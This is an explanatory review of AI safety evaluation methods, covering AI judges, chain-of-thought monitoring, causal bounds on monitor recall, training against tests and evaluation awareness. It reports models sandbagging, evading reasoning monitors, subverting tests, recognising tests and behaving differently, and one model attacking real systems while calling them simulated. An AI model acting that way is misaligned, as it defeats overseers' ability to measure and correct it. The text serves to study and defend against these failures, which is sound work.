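Later assessments continued to rely on Claude models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the previous version, Opus 4.7, to summarise training transcripts and score the new model's behaviour. Anthropic also checked whether Opus 4.7 scored work more favourably when told that Claude had produced it. This check tests whether the label directly affects the scores, but it can't reveal mistakes that both versions share.

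In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company said its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low", and that the change reflected uncertainty. The report included a review by Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the greater uncertainty to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents are relevant to how far to trust the models' behaviour, but they are not evidence that a model tampered with its own scores.

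### Remedies and their evidence

For human graders, the most direct remedy is to collect unaided labels on a random subset of cases. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Large Language Model Hacking*, which examines how often labelling errors lead researchers to false conclusions across 37 annotation tasks in social science. With 100 human labels and no AI labels, about 10% of tests showed an effect where none existed. Mixing human and AI labels without a statistical correction raised this to 30–40%, even with 100,000 AI labels. However, a sample of only 100 human labels misses many real effects. Corrections that combine the two kinds of label also reduced false positives, but could increase the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

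A small sample graded by unaided experts can also correct an AI judge's pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 85% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers. On a random 400 of them, the judge passes 84% but unaided experts pass only 70%. Subtracting that 14-point difference from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 71%. If the judge and the experts disagree on 20% of the sample, the 95% margin of error is about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.5 from the experts' labels alone. The 10,000 automatic grades therefore add very little precision. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

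Excluding each model's verdict on itself takes little work and can change a ranking. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without those verdicts, the averages would be about 4.67 and 4.47, and the two models would swap places.

Evidence for adding unrelated judges is more mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's own models. Adding five smaller open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to measure how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share, instead of assuming that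 judges from different companies are independent.

To protect test tools, developers can freeze the test code before the new model has access to it, and have people or an unrelated system review any later repair. When a repair is unavoidable, they can run both the new model and its predecessor on the old and new versions of the test. If excluding timeouts raises both models' scores by 15 points, the repair has made the test easier without changing the gap between the models. The case for this practice rests more on causal reasoning than on experiments, and frozen tests also go out of date. Opus 4.6 scored nearly 100% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmarks, and the company said that its existing tests in that area could no longer track progress. Developers then have to build harder tests, and under time pressure, the fastest option may be to have the model they are about to test write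 the code.

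## Can a monitor tell what caused an AI system's behaviour?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A monitor, usually another language model, can read it for signs that the system is about to misbehave. Assessors can hide a system's answer from a human grader, but they can't hide the reasoning from this monitor, because the reasoning is the evidence and the monitored system writes it:

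input → reasoning → behaviour
input → behaviour
reasoning → monitor's flag

The second line represents computation that affects the behaviour without appearing in the text. A monitor that reads only the reasoning cannot observe this computation directly.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can still be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend investing in this method alongside other safeguards, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

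In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a chosen property of a model's actions. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. A model that reasons in French is unmonitorable for a monitor that knows no French, even if the reasoning contains everything relevant. The reasoning need not record every step of the computation. A model doing long multiplication may never write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this can still follow the working.

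### Adding a cue to the input

Some properties can be checked without reading the model's reasoning. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes all the tests, the model must have subverted them. It is harder to establish whether something in the input influenced an answer, so Guan and colleagues use an experiment. They run a model many times on the same problem, with a cue in one group of runs and without it in the other. A simple cue is a note that a Stanford professor favours answer D. They record how often the model chooses D in each group, and ask a monitor whether the reasoning shows that the note influenced the choice.

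Other tests use more natural cues, such as a patient's own diagnosis added to a medical case, or demographic details in a chatbot's stored memories of a user. The researchers tell the monitor that the cue was present in every run, although one group of runs did not include it. This keeps the monitor's instructions identical for both groups, so only the model's text differs.

Because the researchers control the cue, a difference between the groups measures its average effect. It doesn't reveal which answers the cue changed. Let *p*₁ be the rate of the behaviour with the cue and *p*₀ the rate without it, and suppose that *p*₁ is higher. Of the behaviours that occur with the cue, the cue must have caused at least the share

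*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁

Guan and colleagues base their measure of detection on this minimum. If the monitor flags a share *T* of the behaviours that occur with the cue, it scores *T*/*R*, capped at 1. They then multiply this score by a measure of how well the monitor avoids false alarms, both in runs without the cue and in runs with the cue but not the behaviour.

### Bounds on causal recall

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, ask what one can infer from this measure about causal recall, the share of cue-caused behaviours that the monitor flags. They count a behaviour as caused by the cue if it occurs with the cue and would not have occurred without it.

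Suppose the model shows the behaviour in 800 of 1,000 runs with the cue and 200 of 1,000 without it, and the monitor flags 480 of the 800. Then *p*₁ = 0.8, *p*₀ = 0.2, *R* = 0.75 and *T* = 0.6. At most about 200 of the 800 runs would have shown the behaviour without the cue, so the cue caused it in at least about 600.

If the cue caused exactly 600 of the behaviours, the monitor's causal recall is highest when all 480 of its flags fall on those cases, which gives 480/600 = 0.80. Recall is lowest when the monitor flags all 200 of the other behaviours, because only 280 flags are then left for the 600 caused by the cue, which gives 280/600 = 0.47.

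The general result follows from the same reasoning. Let *c* be the share of the behaviours that the cue caused, *r* the causal recall, and *s* the rate at which the monitor flags the remaining behaviours. The observed detection rate averages the two:

*T* = *cr* + (1 − *c*)*s*

Solving for *r* gives [*T* − (1 − *c*)*s*]/*c*. The experiment doesn't reveal *s*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and it shows only that *c* is at least *R*. Setting *c* = *R* and trying both extremes of *s* gives the bounds:

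max(0, (*T* + *R* − 1)/*R*) ≤ causal recall ≤ min(1, *T*/*R*)

Causal recall stays within this range even if *c* is larger. In the example, the cue might have prevented the behaviour in some runs while causing it in others. If it caused all 800 of the observed behaviours, causal recall would be exactly 0.60. The bounds therefore allow the cue to have opposite effects in different runs, but they require the model, its settings and the monitoring procedure to be the same in both groups, with each run starting afresh.

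More runs would make the estimates of *p*₁, *p*₀ and *T* more precise but would not narrow the range of 0.47 to 0.80. Each run is done either with the cue or without it, so nobody observes what the same run would have done in the other condition. This is called partial identification. With few runs, sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If each group had only 30 runs, *T* would come from about 24 behaviours, and its 95% interval alone would be roughly 0.40 to 0.80.

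The upper bound, *T*/*R*, is the detection measure that Guan and colleagues had already introduced. It can overstate how well a monitor detects caused behaviours. In the example, a monitor that flags 75% of the behaviours, regardless of whether the cue caused them, gets a perfect 1 although it misses a quarter of the caused ones. The lower bound for the same monitor is 0.67. Guan, Xie and Baker published equivalent upper and lower bounds in an OpenAI research note, *Beyond g-mean²*, on 20 October 2026. Fu and colleagues derived theirs independently and had released code for the lower bound six days earlier.

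### What narrows the range

If the behaviour never occurs without the cue, *p*₀ is 0 and *R* is 1. The cue then caused every instance of the behaviour, so causal recall equals *T*. When neither bound is 0 or 1, the width of the range is *p*₀/(*p*₁ − *p*₀). In the example, lowering *p*₀ from 0.2 to 0.02 would narrow the range to between 0.59 and 0.62. Guan and colleagues therefore recommend tasks with low base rates, such as open-ended questions, where a model is less likely to give the cued answer by chance.

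Some cues make this difficult. In one of the medical tests, the patient suggests the correct diagnosis, which a better model will reach more often without help. If a model gives that diagnosis in 90% of runs with the suggestion and 70% without it, *R* is only 0.22, and a detection rate of 0.6 is compatible with any causal recall from 0 to 1. The test can therefore become less informative as models improve, even if their reasoning remains equally open.

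We can also assume that the monitor is at least as likely to flag a behaviour that the cue caused as one that would have happened anyway. Causal recall then can't be below *T*, which narrows the range in the example to 0.60–0.80. The assumption is plausible for an ordinary monitor reading ordinary reasoning. It would fail if the model tended to leave the cue out of its reasoning in just those cases where the cue changed its answer, which is the kind of failure the monitor is meant to catch.

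The definition of a caused behaviour also matters. Guan and colleagues describe a model that follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four answers. It gives the hinted answer in 85% of runs, and 94% of those answers come from following the hint. But in a quarter of the cases where it followed the hint, guessing would have produced the same answer. Under the stricter definition of Fu and colleagues, which excludes these cases, the hint caused only 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flagged every case of hint-following would have a causal recall of 1, although the bounds on it would be 0.92 and 1. It would also flag some answers that the hint influenced but did not change.

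Causal recall also doesn't count false attributions. In the running example, the cue caused between 280 and 480 of the 480 behaviours the monitor flagged, so anywhere from 58% to 100% of the flags could be correct. The usual false-alarm rates don't measure this share, because they cover only runs without the cue or without the behaviour. Guan and colleagues partly address the problem with handwritten examples in which the model mentions the cue but shows the behaviour for some other reason. Their monitor rarely flagged these.

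### Training models to mention the cue

Fu and colleagues used both bounds to test whether training can make reasoning easier to monitor. They used three methods to train three open-weight models, two Qwen and one Mistral, on pairs of problems with and without a cue. The first method fine-tuned each model on explanations written by a copy of itself that had extra guidance to describe the cue's role. In the second, the guided copy scored the model's own reasoning word by word. The third was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs.

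They then tested each model on twelve tasks with three different monitors, which gave 27 combinations of model, method and monitor. To get the scores, they multiplied each bound by the share of runs the monitor correctly left unflagged when the cue was present but the behaviour did not occur. The upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations, and the lower-bound score rose in 26. The largest gains came from reinforcement learning on the Mistral model, where one monitor's upper-bound score rose from 45.76 to 76.28 and its lower-bound score from 36.55 to 61.60, on a scale of 0 to 100.

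Results on individual tasks varied more, and some scores fell considerably. For the smaller Qwen model, on logic problems with a suggested answer, the word-by-word method raised the upper score by 12.45 points but lowered the lower score by 6.22, so the upper score alone would have suggested a clear improvement.

A change in the base rate could produce this pattern without any change in detection. Suppose that *p*₁ stays at 0.8 and *T* at 0.6, but after training the model shows the behaviour in 28% of runs without the cue, up from 20%. *R* falls from 0.75 to 0.65, so the upper bound rises from 0.80 to 0.92 and the lower bound falls from 0.47 to 0.38. The wider bounds make the experiment less informative about causal recall. Fu and colleagues don't say whether this explains their result, and changes in detection or false alarms could also have contributed.

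Even if both scores rise, the explanations may not have become more accurate. In the reinforcement learning experiment, a judge model gave 4 points when the behaviour occurred and the reasoning cited the cue as a reason for it. It deducted 2 points when the behaviour occurred but the reasoning didn't cite the cue as a reason, or when the reasoning committed to the behaviour because of the cue but the answer didn't show it. A model that would have behaved the same way without the cue therefore earned more by citing the cue than by giving its real reason. If a model learned to cite the cue every time it showed the behaviour, the monitor could flag every case and both bounds would equal 1, even if many of the attributions were false.

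One test asked the larger Qwen model to market a VPN app that secretly analyses its users' data, and warned that downloads might suffer unless it promoted privacy. The original model rejected this pressure in its reasoning but promoted privacy in its answer anyway. The three monitors flagged the response in 0, 0 and 1 of four readings. After each kind of training, the model cited the pressure in its reasoning, and all three monitors flagged the response every time. The contradiction between the original model's reasoning and its answer is a reason to distrust that reasoning, but these four responses don't show what the original or trained versions would have answered without the pressure. Fu and colleagues caution that higher scores do not establish higher causal recall or more faithful reasoning.

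### What information the reasoning must contain

A monitor that reads only an AI system's reasoning cannot do better than chance unless the reasoning has mutual information with the behaviour. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If there is none, the monitor will flag the same share of runs, *f*, whether or not the behaviour occurs. It will catch a share *f* of the behaviours and correctly clear a share 1 − *f* of the other runs. However good the monitor is, the product of these two shares is at most 0.25, the score that Guan and colleagues give for a random monitor.

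Some mutual information is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The monitor must also be able to extract it, as the French example shows, and it must be about what caused the behaviour. Reasoning that always ends with "so the answer is D" before the model answers D is perfectly informative about the answer, but may contain nothing about whether the professor's note led to it. To identify causes, a monitor needs information that separates behaviours caused by the cue from those that would have happened anyway.

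*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports a training method that needs no labels or monitor and rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models the researchers had not altered in this way. Fu and colleagues object that a similar objective in earlier work by Anwar and colleagues can also encourage models to include information unrelated to the property of interest. A model could therefore become easier to predict without revealing any more about what influenced it.

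### Noise and other weaknesses of the tests

Chance variation in the intervention tests can also look like concealment. OpenAI's sandbagging test checks whether a model deliberately gives wrong answers after learning that it won't be deployed if it shows dangerous knowledge. The monitorability score on this test appeared to fall during one long reinforcement learning run, but *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later traced the fall to sampling noise.

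The experiment ran each problem 30 times with the cue and 30 times without it, and kept every problem on which wrong answers were more common with the cue. Suppose a model ignores the cue and gets a problem wrong 30% of the time either way. Chance will typically separate the two rates by about 12 percentage points, and nearly half of such problems will appear to show sandbagging. If there are 13 wrong answers with the cue and 9 without it, the formula attributes at least 31% of the 13 to the cue. A monitor that correctly finds no sandbagging in the reasoning then scores 0, and the model appears to be hiding something.

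Keeping only problems with a statistically significant effect doesn't fully solve this, because the problems that pass are often those where chance exaggerated the effect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to select problems and the other 40% to score them. With this correction, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems qualified in the later part of the training run, so there was no reliable score to report. Fu and colleagues used only eight runs per group and describe no such split, so their results on individual tasks may be quite noisy.

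Other tests in the OpenAI suite avoid the problem of unknown causes but have different weaknesses. Some use mathematics and physics problems with a few known solutions, and check whether the monitor can find one of these in the reasoning behind a correct answer. They can't measure false alarms, because a model with a wrong answer may have used the right method and made a mistake. Sabotage tests need a definition of misbehaviour. The original labels could count a failed sabotage attempt as "harmless", so a monitor that noticed the attempt was marked wrong. Guan and colleagues removed some of these cases as a temporary fix.

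Researchers choose the cues in advance and tell the monitor what to look for, so a high score shows only that a monitor can recognise the influence of a known cue. In ordinary use, a monitor must often work out which of many details in a long input mattered, and it has no matching runs without those details to compare. Fu and colleagues also did not test models that were trying to conceal their reasons.

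### Monitorability of the newest models

The first results from the OpenAI suite, in late 2025, were encouraging, with most of the models tested fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale used at the time. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute.

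Korbak, Carroll and Baker studied a related risk, controllability, which is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request. They concluded that it was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time, but proposed tracking it as an early warning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as describing a "substantial decrease". The decline also affected monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. On reasoning of between 750 and 1,250 tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed requests to change how it reasoned 1.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra, according to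 Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text. The company stresses that the results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors.

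Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate of correct flags is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share that the monitor catches. If Sol misbehaved in 2% of tasks and the monitor caught 80% of cases, it would flag 1.6% of tasks. A rate of 0.8% for Astra could mean that it misbehaves half as often as Sol, or just as often but the monitor catches only 40% of cases. The flag count alone can't distinguish between these explanations, though OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests of whether it respects security boundaries.

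The trend continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI found was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that such monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters, but accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

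OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the pressure on monitorability to several stages of development. Models that predicted text better after initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence linking better text prediction to a greater ability to work without written reasoning, and calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models.

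## What changes when a system is trained on, selected by or aware of its assessment?

Developers use tests to shape a model as well as to measure it. They run the tests on snapshots of the model during training, change the training when the results look bad, and release a version that does well. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes will get a pass whether or not the model is safe.

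### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose 5% of candidate models have a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 80% of the flawed ones and never fails a sound one. Of 1,000 candidates, 50 are flawed. Ten of these pass, along with all 950 sound ones. If the developer discards every candidate that fails, 10 of the remaining 960, or 1.0%, are flawed.

Now suppose the developer uses the test to steer training. The training removes whatever the test detects but leaves the flaw in place, so flawed candidates are as common as before, but 90% of them now pass. Of the 995 candidates that pass, 45, or 4.5%, are flawed. That share is more than four times as high as before, but the overall pass rate has only risen from 96% to 99.5%, which looks like a small improvement.

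Repeated testing can have a similar effect even if nobody trains on the results. If each flawed snapshot independently has a 20% chance of passing, and the team releases the first of three snapshots to pass, a flawed model gets through 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. About 2.5% of released models are then flawed.

However, steering may also work as intended and make flawed candidates rarer:

| | Flawed candidates | Flawed candidates that pass | Overall pass rate | Flawed share of those that pass |
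|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5% | 20% | 96% | 1.0% |
| Steering hides the flaw | 5% | 90% | 99.5% | 4.5% |
| Steering removes the flaw | 0.625% | 20% | 99.5% | 0.13% |

The failure rate alone cannot show how common the flaw is, because the rate also depends on how often the test catches the flaw. The same is true of the flag counts for GPT-6 Astra.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for saving a good test until training is over. In its example, a developer's methods produce an aligned model (one with the intended goals) 10% of the time. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, the share of passing models that are aligned probably stays near 10%. This assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model can turn a fail into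 a pass.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, separates the two effects of steering:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test may still be worthwhile if it raises the odds before the test, even if it reduces the last ratio from 9 to 1 and so makes the test useless. If it made 60% of models aligned and every model passed, 60% of passing models would be aligned, compared with 50% when the test is saved. Saving the test also takes more training, because only 18% of models pass in the example and the developer needs between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that does. If the methods share weaknesses, each failure is also a reason to expect less of the next attempt.

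A second test that played no part in training could show whether steering removed the flaw or hid it. Suppose this test also catches 80% of flawed candidates, and steering has not changed that. It would fail 4% of all candidates if the flaw were as common as before, but only 0.5% if steering had made it rarer. Developers could also plant a known flaw in some models, steer their training in the same way, and count how many pass the original test. This would measure what share of flawed models the original test still catches, provided planted flaws respond to training as natural ones do.

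Both checks require many models. With 20 candidates, the second test would find an average of 0.8 failures in one case and 0.1 in the other, so it would often find no failures in either case. If the team changes the training after a failure on the second test, that test also influences training. Records from early snapshots can help, because a model may fail more openly before it has learned to pass.

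There is some evidence that steering can improve behaviour beyond the tests that guide it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. The company measured this with an evaluation held out from training.

### When graders could read the reasoning

Steering can also happen by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI graders had been able to read some recent models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and that the graders' scores had contributed to the models' rewards. This is a concern because optimising a system against a monitor can weaken the monitor's signal. OpenAI discovered the problem by building an automatic detector and running it on past training. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that saw an early draft of OpenAI's report, sets out the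 evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training transcripts. OpenAI checked whether access to the reasoning changed the grader's scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score described earlier, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found the monitorability score unaffected.

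The rerun is the most informative of these comparisons, because a score that is constant over time could hide two changes that cancel out. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it ran separate experiments on the effects of grading reasoning. All but one of these exposed more samples than the training of any affected model did. The exposure was not enough to change the properties the researchers examined, and OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done substantial damage.

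Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident raised. Its remaining doubts are partly about statistical sensitivity. If two graders without access disagree on 3% of transcripts, the comparison could easily miss an effect of access on 1% of them. Such an effect could still matter in a very large training run. In the review's hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens, 1% of the exposed 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens.

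The monitorability score might also not reflect the relevant change. Suppose a model mentioned misaligned goals in 0.1% of the exposed transcripts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. This would affect 0.0015% of the training transcripts (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). The model might stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its score, stayed the same. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed this kind of evidence. In that case, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, but developers would have lost a warning about the model's goals.

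The accidental grading is also only one possible cause of less informative reasoning. Redwood Research notes that models can inherit habits from earlier models whose outputs they train on, and that rewarding good answers can change the reasoning too. Either of these could have a larger effect than the accidental grading.

Anthropic mistakenly exposed the models' reasoning to the training signal in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this did less damage to the company's safety case than it might have, because its risk report did not rely much on monitoring the reasoning.

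### Can models distinguish a test from real use?

A test that never influenced training can still give misleading results if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied it for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each played a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another AI model played the users and invented the output of the assistant's tools.

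The researchers found no clear sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but those that people reviewed were all false alarms. To find out how far to trust this result, the researchers examined two features that might give a test away. The task might be unusually sensitive, or the simulated environment might look fake. They compared three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
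|---|---|---|
| AISI staff using Claude Code, a coding assistant | Ordinary | Real |
| Summaries of the staff's tasks, run in the simulation | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | Sensitive research | Simulated |

The three Claude models then read pairs of transcripts and chose the one more likely to come from a test. When both tasks were ordinary, Opus 4.5 chose correctly 62% of the time, and most models did worse than the 50% expected by chance. The simulated environment therefore seemed fairly realistic, although a model that scored far below 50% would also be detecting a difference but mislabelling it. The models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, often because the stakes were so high.

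Writing style may confound this comparison. All the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts that it had produced itself, so the two sets could differ in style as well as in environment, except when Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) later found that the identity of the model that produced a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed to other models.

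Souly and colleagues also counted how often models, unprompted, raised the possibility of a test. Opus 4.5 did this in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Many of these mentions were passing remarks, and the model then carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

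Even these counts involve selection, because the model running the test could rewind a conversation when the other model became suspicious and try a different approach. Counting only the final version of each conversation would leave out many of the suspicious ones, so Souly and colleagues also report averages over all versions.

Newer models tend to be better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where AUC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than the older ones from the same company. UK AISI later found that every model it tested, including Claude Mythos Preview, could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked.

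Training may contribute to a model's ability to recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 said it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. If misbehaviour falls over the same period, the model may have become safer, or it may have become better at recognising tests.

### When the test changes the behaviour

An assessor who runs a test wants to know how the model would handle the same task in real use. But the test also supplies cues that it is a test:

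task → behaviour
test → cues → model's suspicion → behaviour

If the model responds to cues that it is being tested, the test changes the mechanism it is meant to measure. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and 1% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases, it misbehaves in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% of them. If it suspects a test in 5% of real cases, it misbehaves in about 9.6% of those. Running more tests would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the real rate.

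Assessment has an overlap problem if every test contains some cue that real use lacks, because a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when the cue is present will produce the same test results. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the reason a model responds to the cue makes no difference here. A model that has overfitted to the style of tests can look the same in testing as one that behaves well strategically.

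However, a test can still be valid when the model recognises it. Souly and colleagues point out that a sensitive task might make a model equally suspicious in real use, in which case the test would still represent how the model handles that task. The bias comes from cues that differ between testing and real use and also affect behaviour.

The simplest way to look for an effect of test awareness is to compare cases in which the model mentions a test with those in which it does not. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. But an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to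 refuse, then carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

Experiments provide better evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested this way. Because the researchers controlled the note, we can conclude that it caused the reduction, though it may have worked partly as a hint to be careful.

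Another approach is to change a model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features of Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. One would expect this if awareness of being tested had been restraining the model, but suppressing those features might also have made it less alert to suspicious requests in general.

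*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real-world consequences. A test could therefore overstate misbehaviour as well as understate it.

A model's written remarks about being tested are a poor measure of whether it has detected a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open-weight models that helped to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. But the correlation between these signals and what the models wrote about being tested never exceeded 0.19, and was mostly no higher than for a random internal signal. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

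A model's stated suspicion that its environment is simulated may not explain its behaviour either. In four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first took such statements to explain the attacks.

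Anthropic later reran the model from points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The model's stated belief was therefore weak evidence of what had caused its behaviour. Anthropic now attributes the incident partly to biased reasoning and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. Its audits before release had not revealed a risk of misbehaviour this serious.

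Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident to test other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it does not show how often these models would attack a real system they had mistaken for a test.

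## Do the limits known from feedback systems apply to AI monitoring?

Most of the known limits on learning from feedback come from mathematical results about forecasts, markets, machines and abstract causal graphs. They apply to AI monitoring only where their assumptions hold:

| Limit | Assumption behind it | Does AI monitoring meet it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic outputs leave no overlap | Identical cases always receive the same output | Usually not for sampled text, but yes for a rule such as "block every flagged action" | Logs can show the effects of short or slightly changed outputs, but not what blocked actions would have done |
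| A loop without external excitation can hide the effect of its inputs | One fixed, simple rule makes every adjustment | Often, if scores alone determine updates | Developers should randomise the timing or reach of some updates |
| Different structures inside a loop can produce the same data | The analyst has only passive data from a settled loop | Rarely for developers with dated logs, but often for outsiders who see only summary scores | Developers should keep dated logs and change one part at a time |
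| Some quantities have only a known range | Nobody sees the same run under two conditions | Yes in ordinary tests; reruns offer a partial escape | Assessors should report the range, or the assumption that narrows it |

Some researchers have applied causal models directly to AI oversight. Fu and colleagues derived their bounds on causal recall (the share of cue-caused behaviours that a monitor flags) by representing a model's run and the monitor's verdict as a system of equations with random inputs. They assume that the model and the monitor stay the same, so their analysis does not cover a monitor whose flags lead developers to change the model. The first three rows of the table apply results from other fields, so they are less certain.

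A larger sample of the same kind cannot decide between explanations that fit it equally well. More access can help, because new records or a new experiment add facts that the explanations must fit. Stronger assumptions rule out explanations without any new data. In the skin-lesion example, hiding the AI's label from some raters was a new experiment, and the claim that raters defer at most half the time was an assumption.

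### Sampled text as an experiment

A language model usually picks each token (a word or word fragment) at random, using probabilities it calculates from the text so far. The same question can therefore get different answers by chance, and the developer can record how likely each answer was. Human decision-makers rarely leave such a record. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that Swaminathan and Joachims stressed in 2015 how important it is to log these probabilities.

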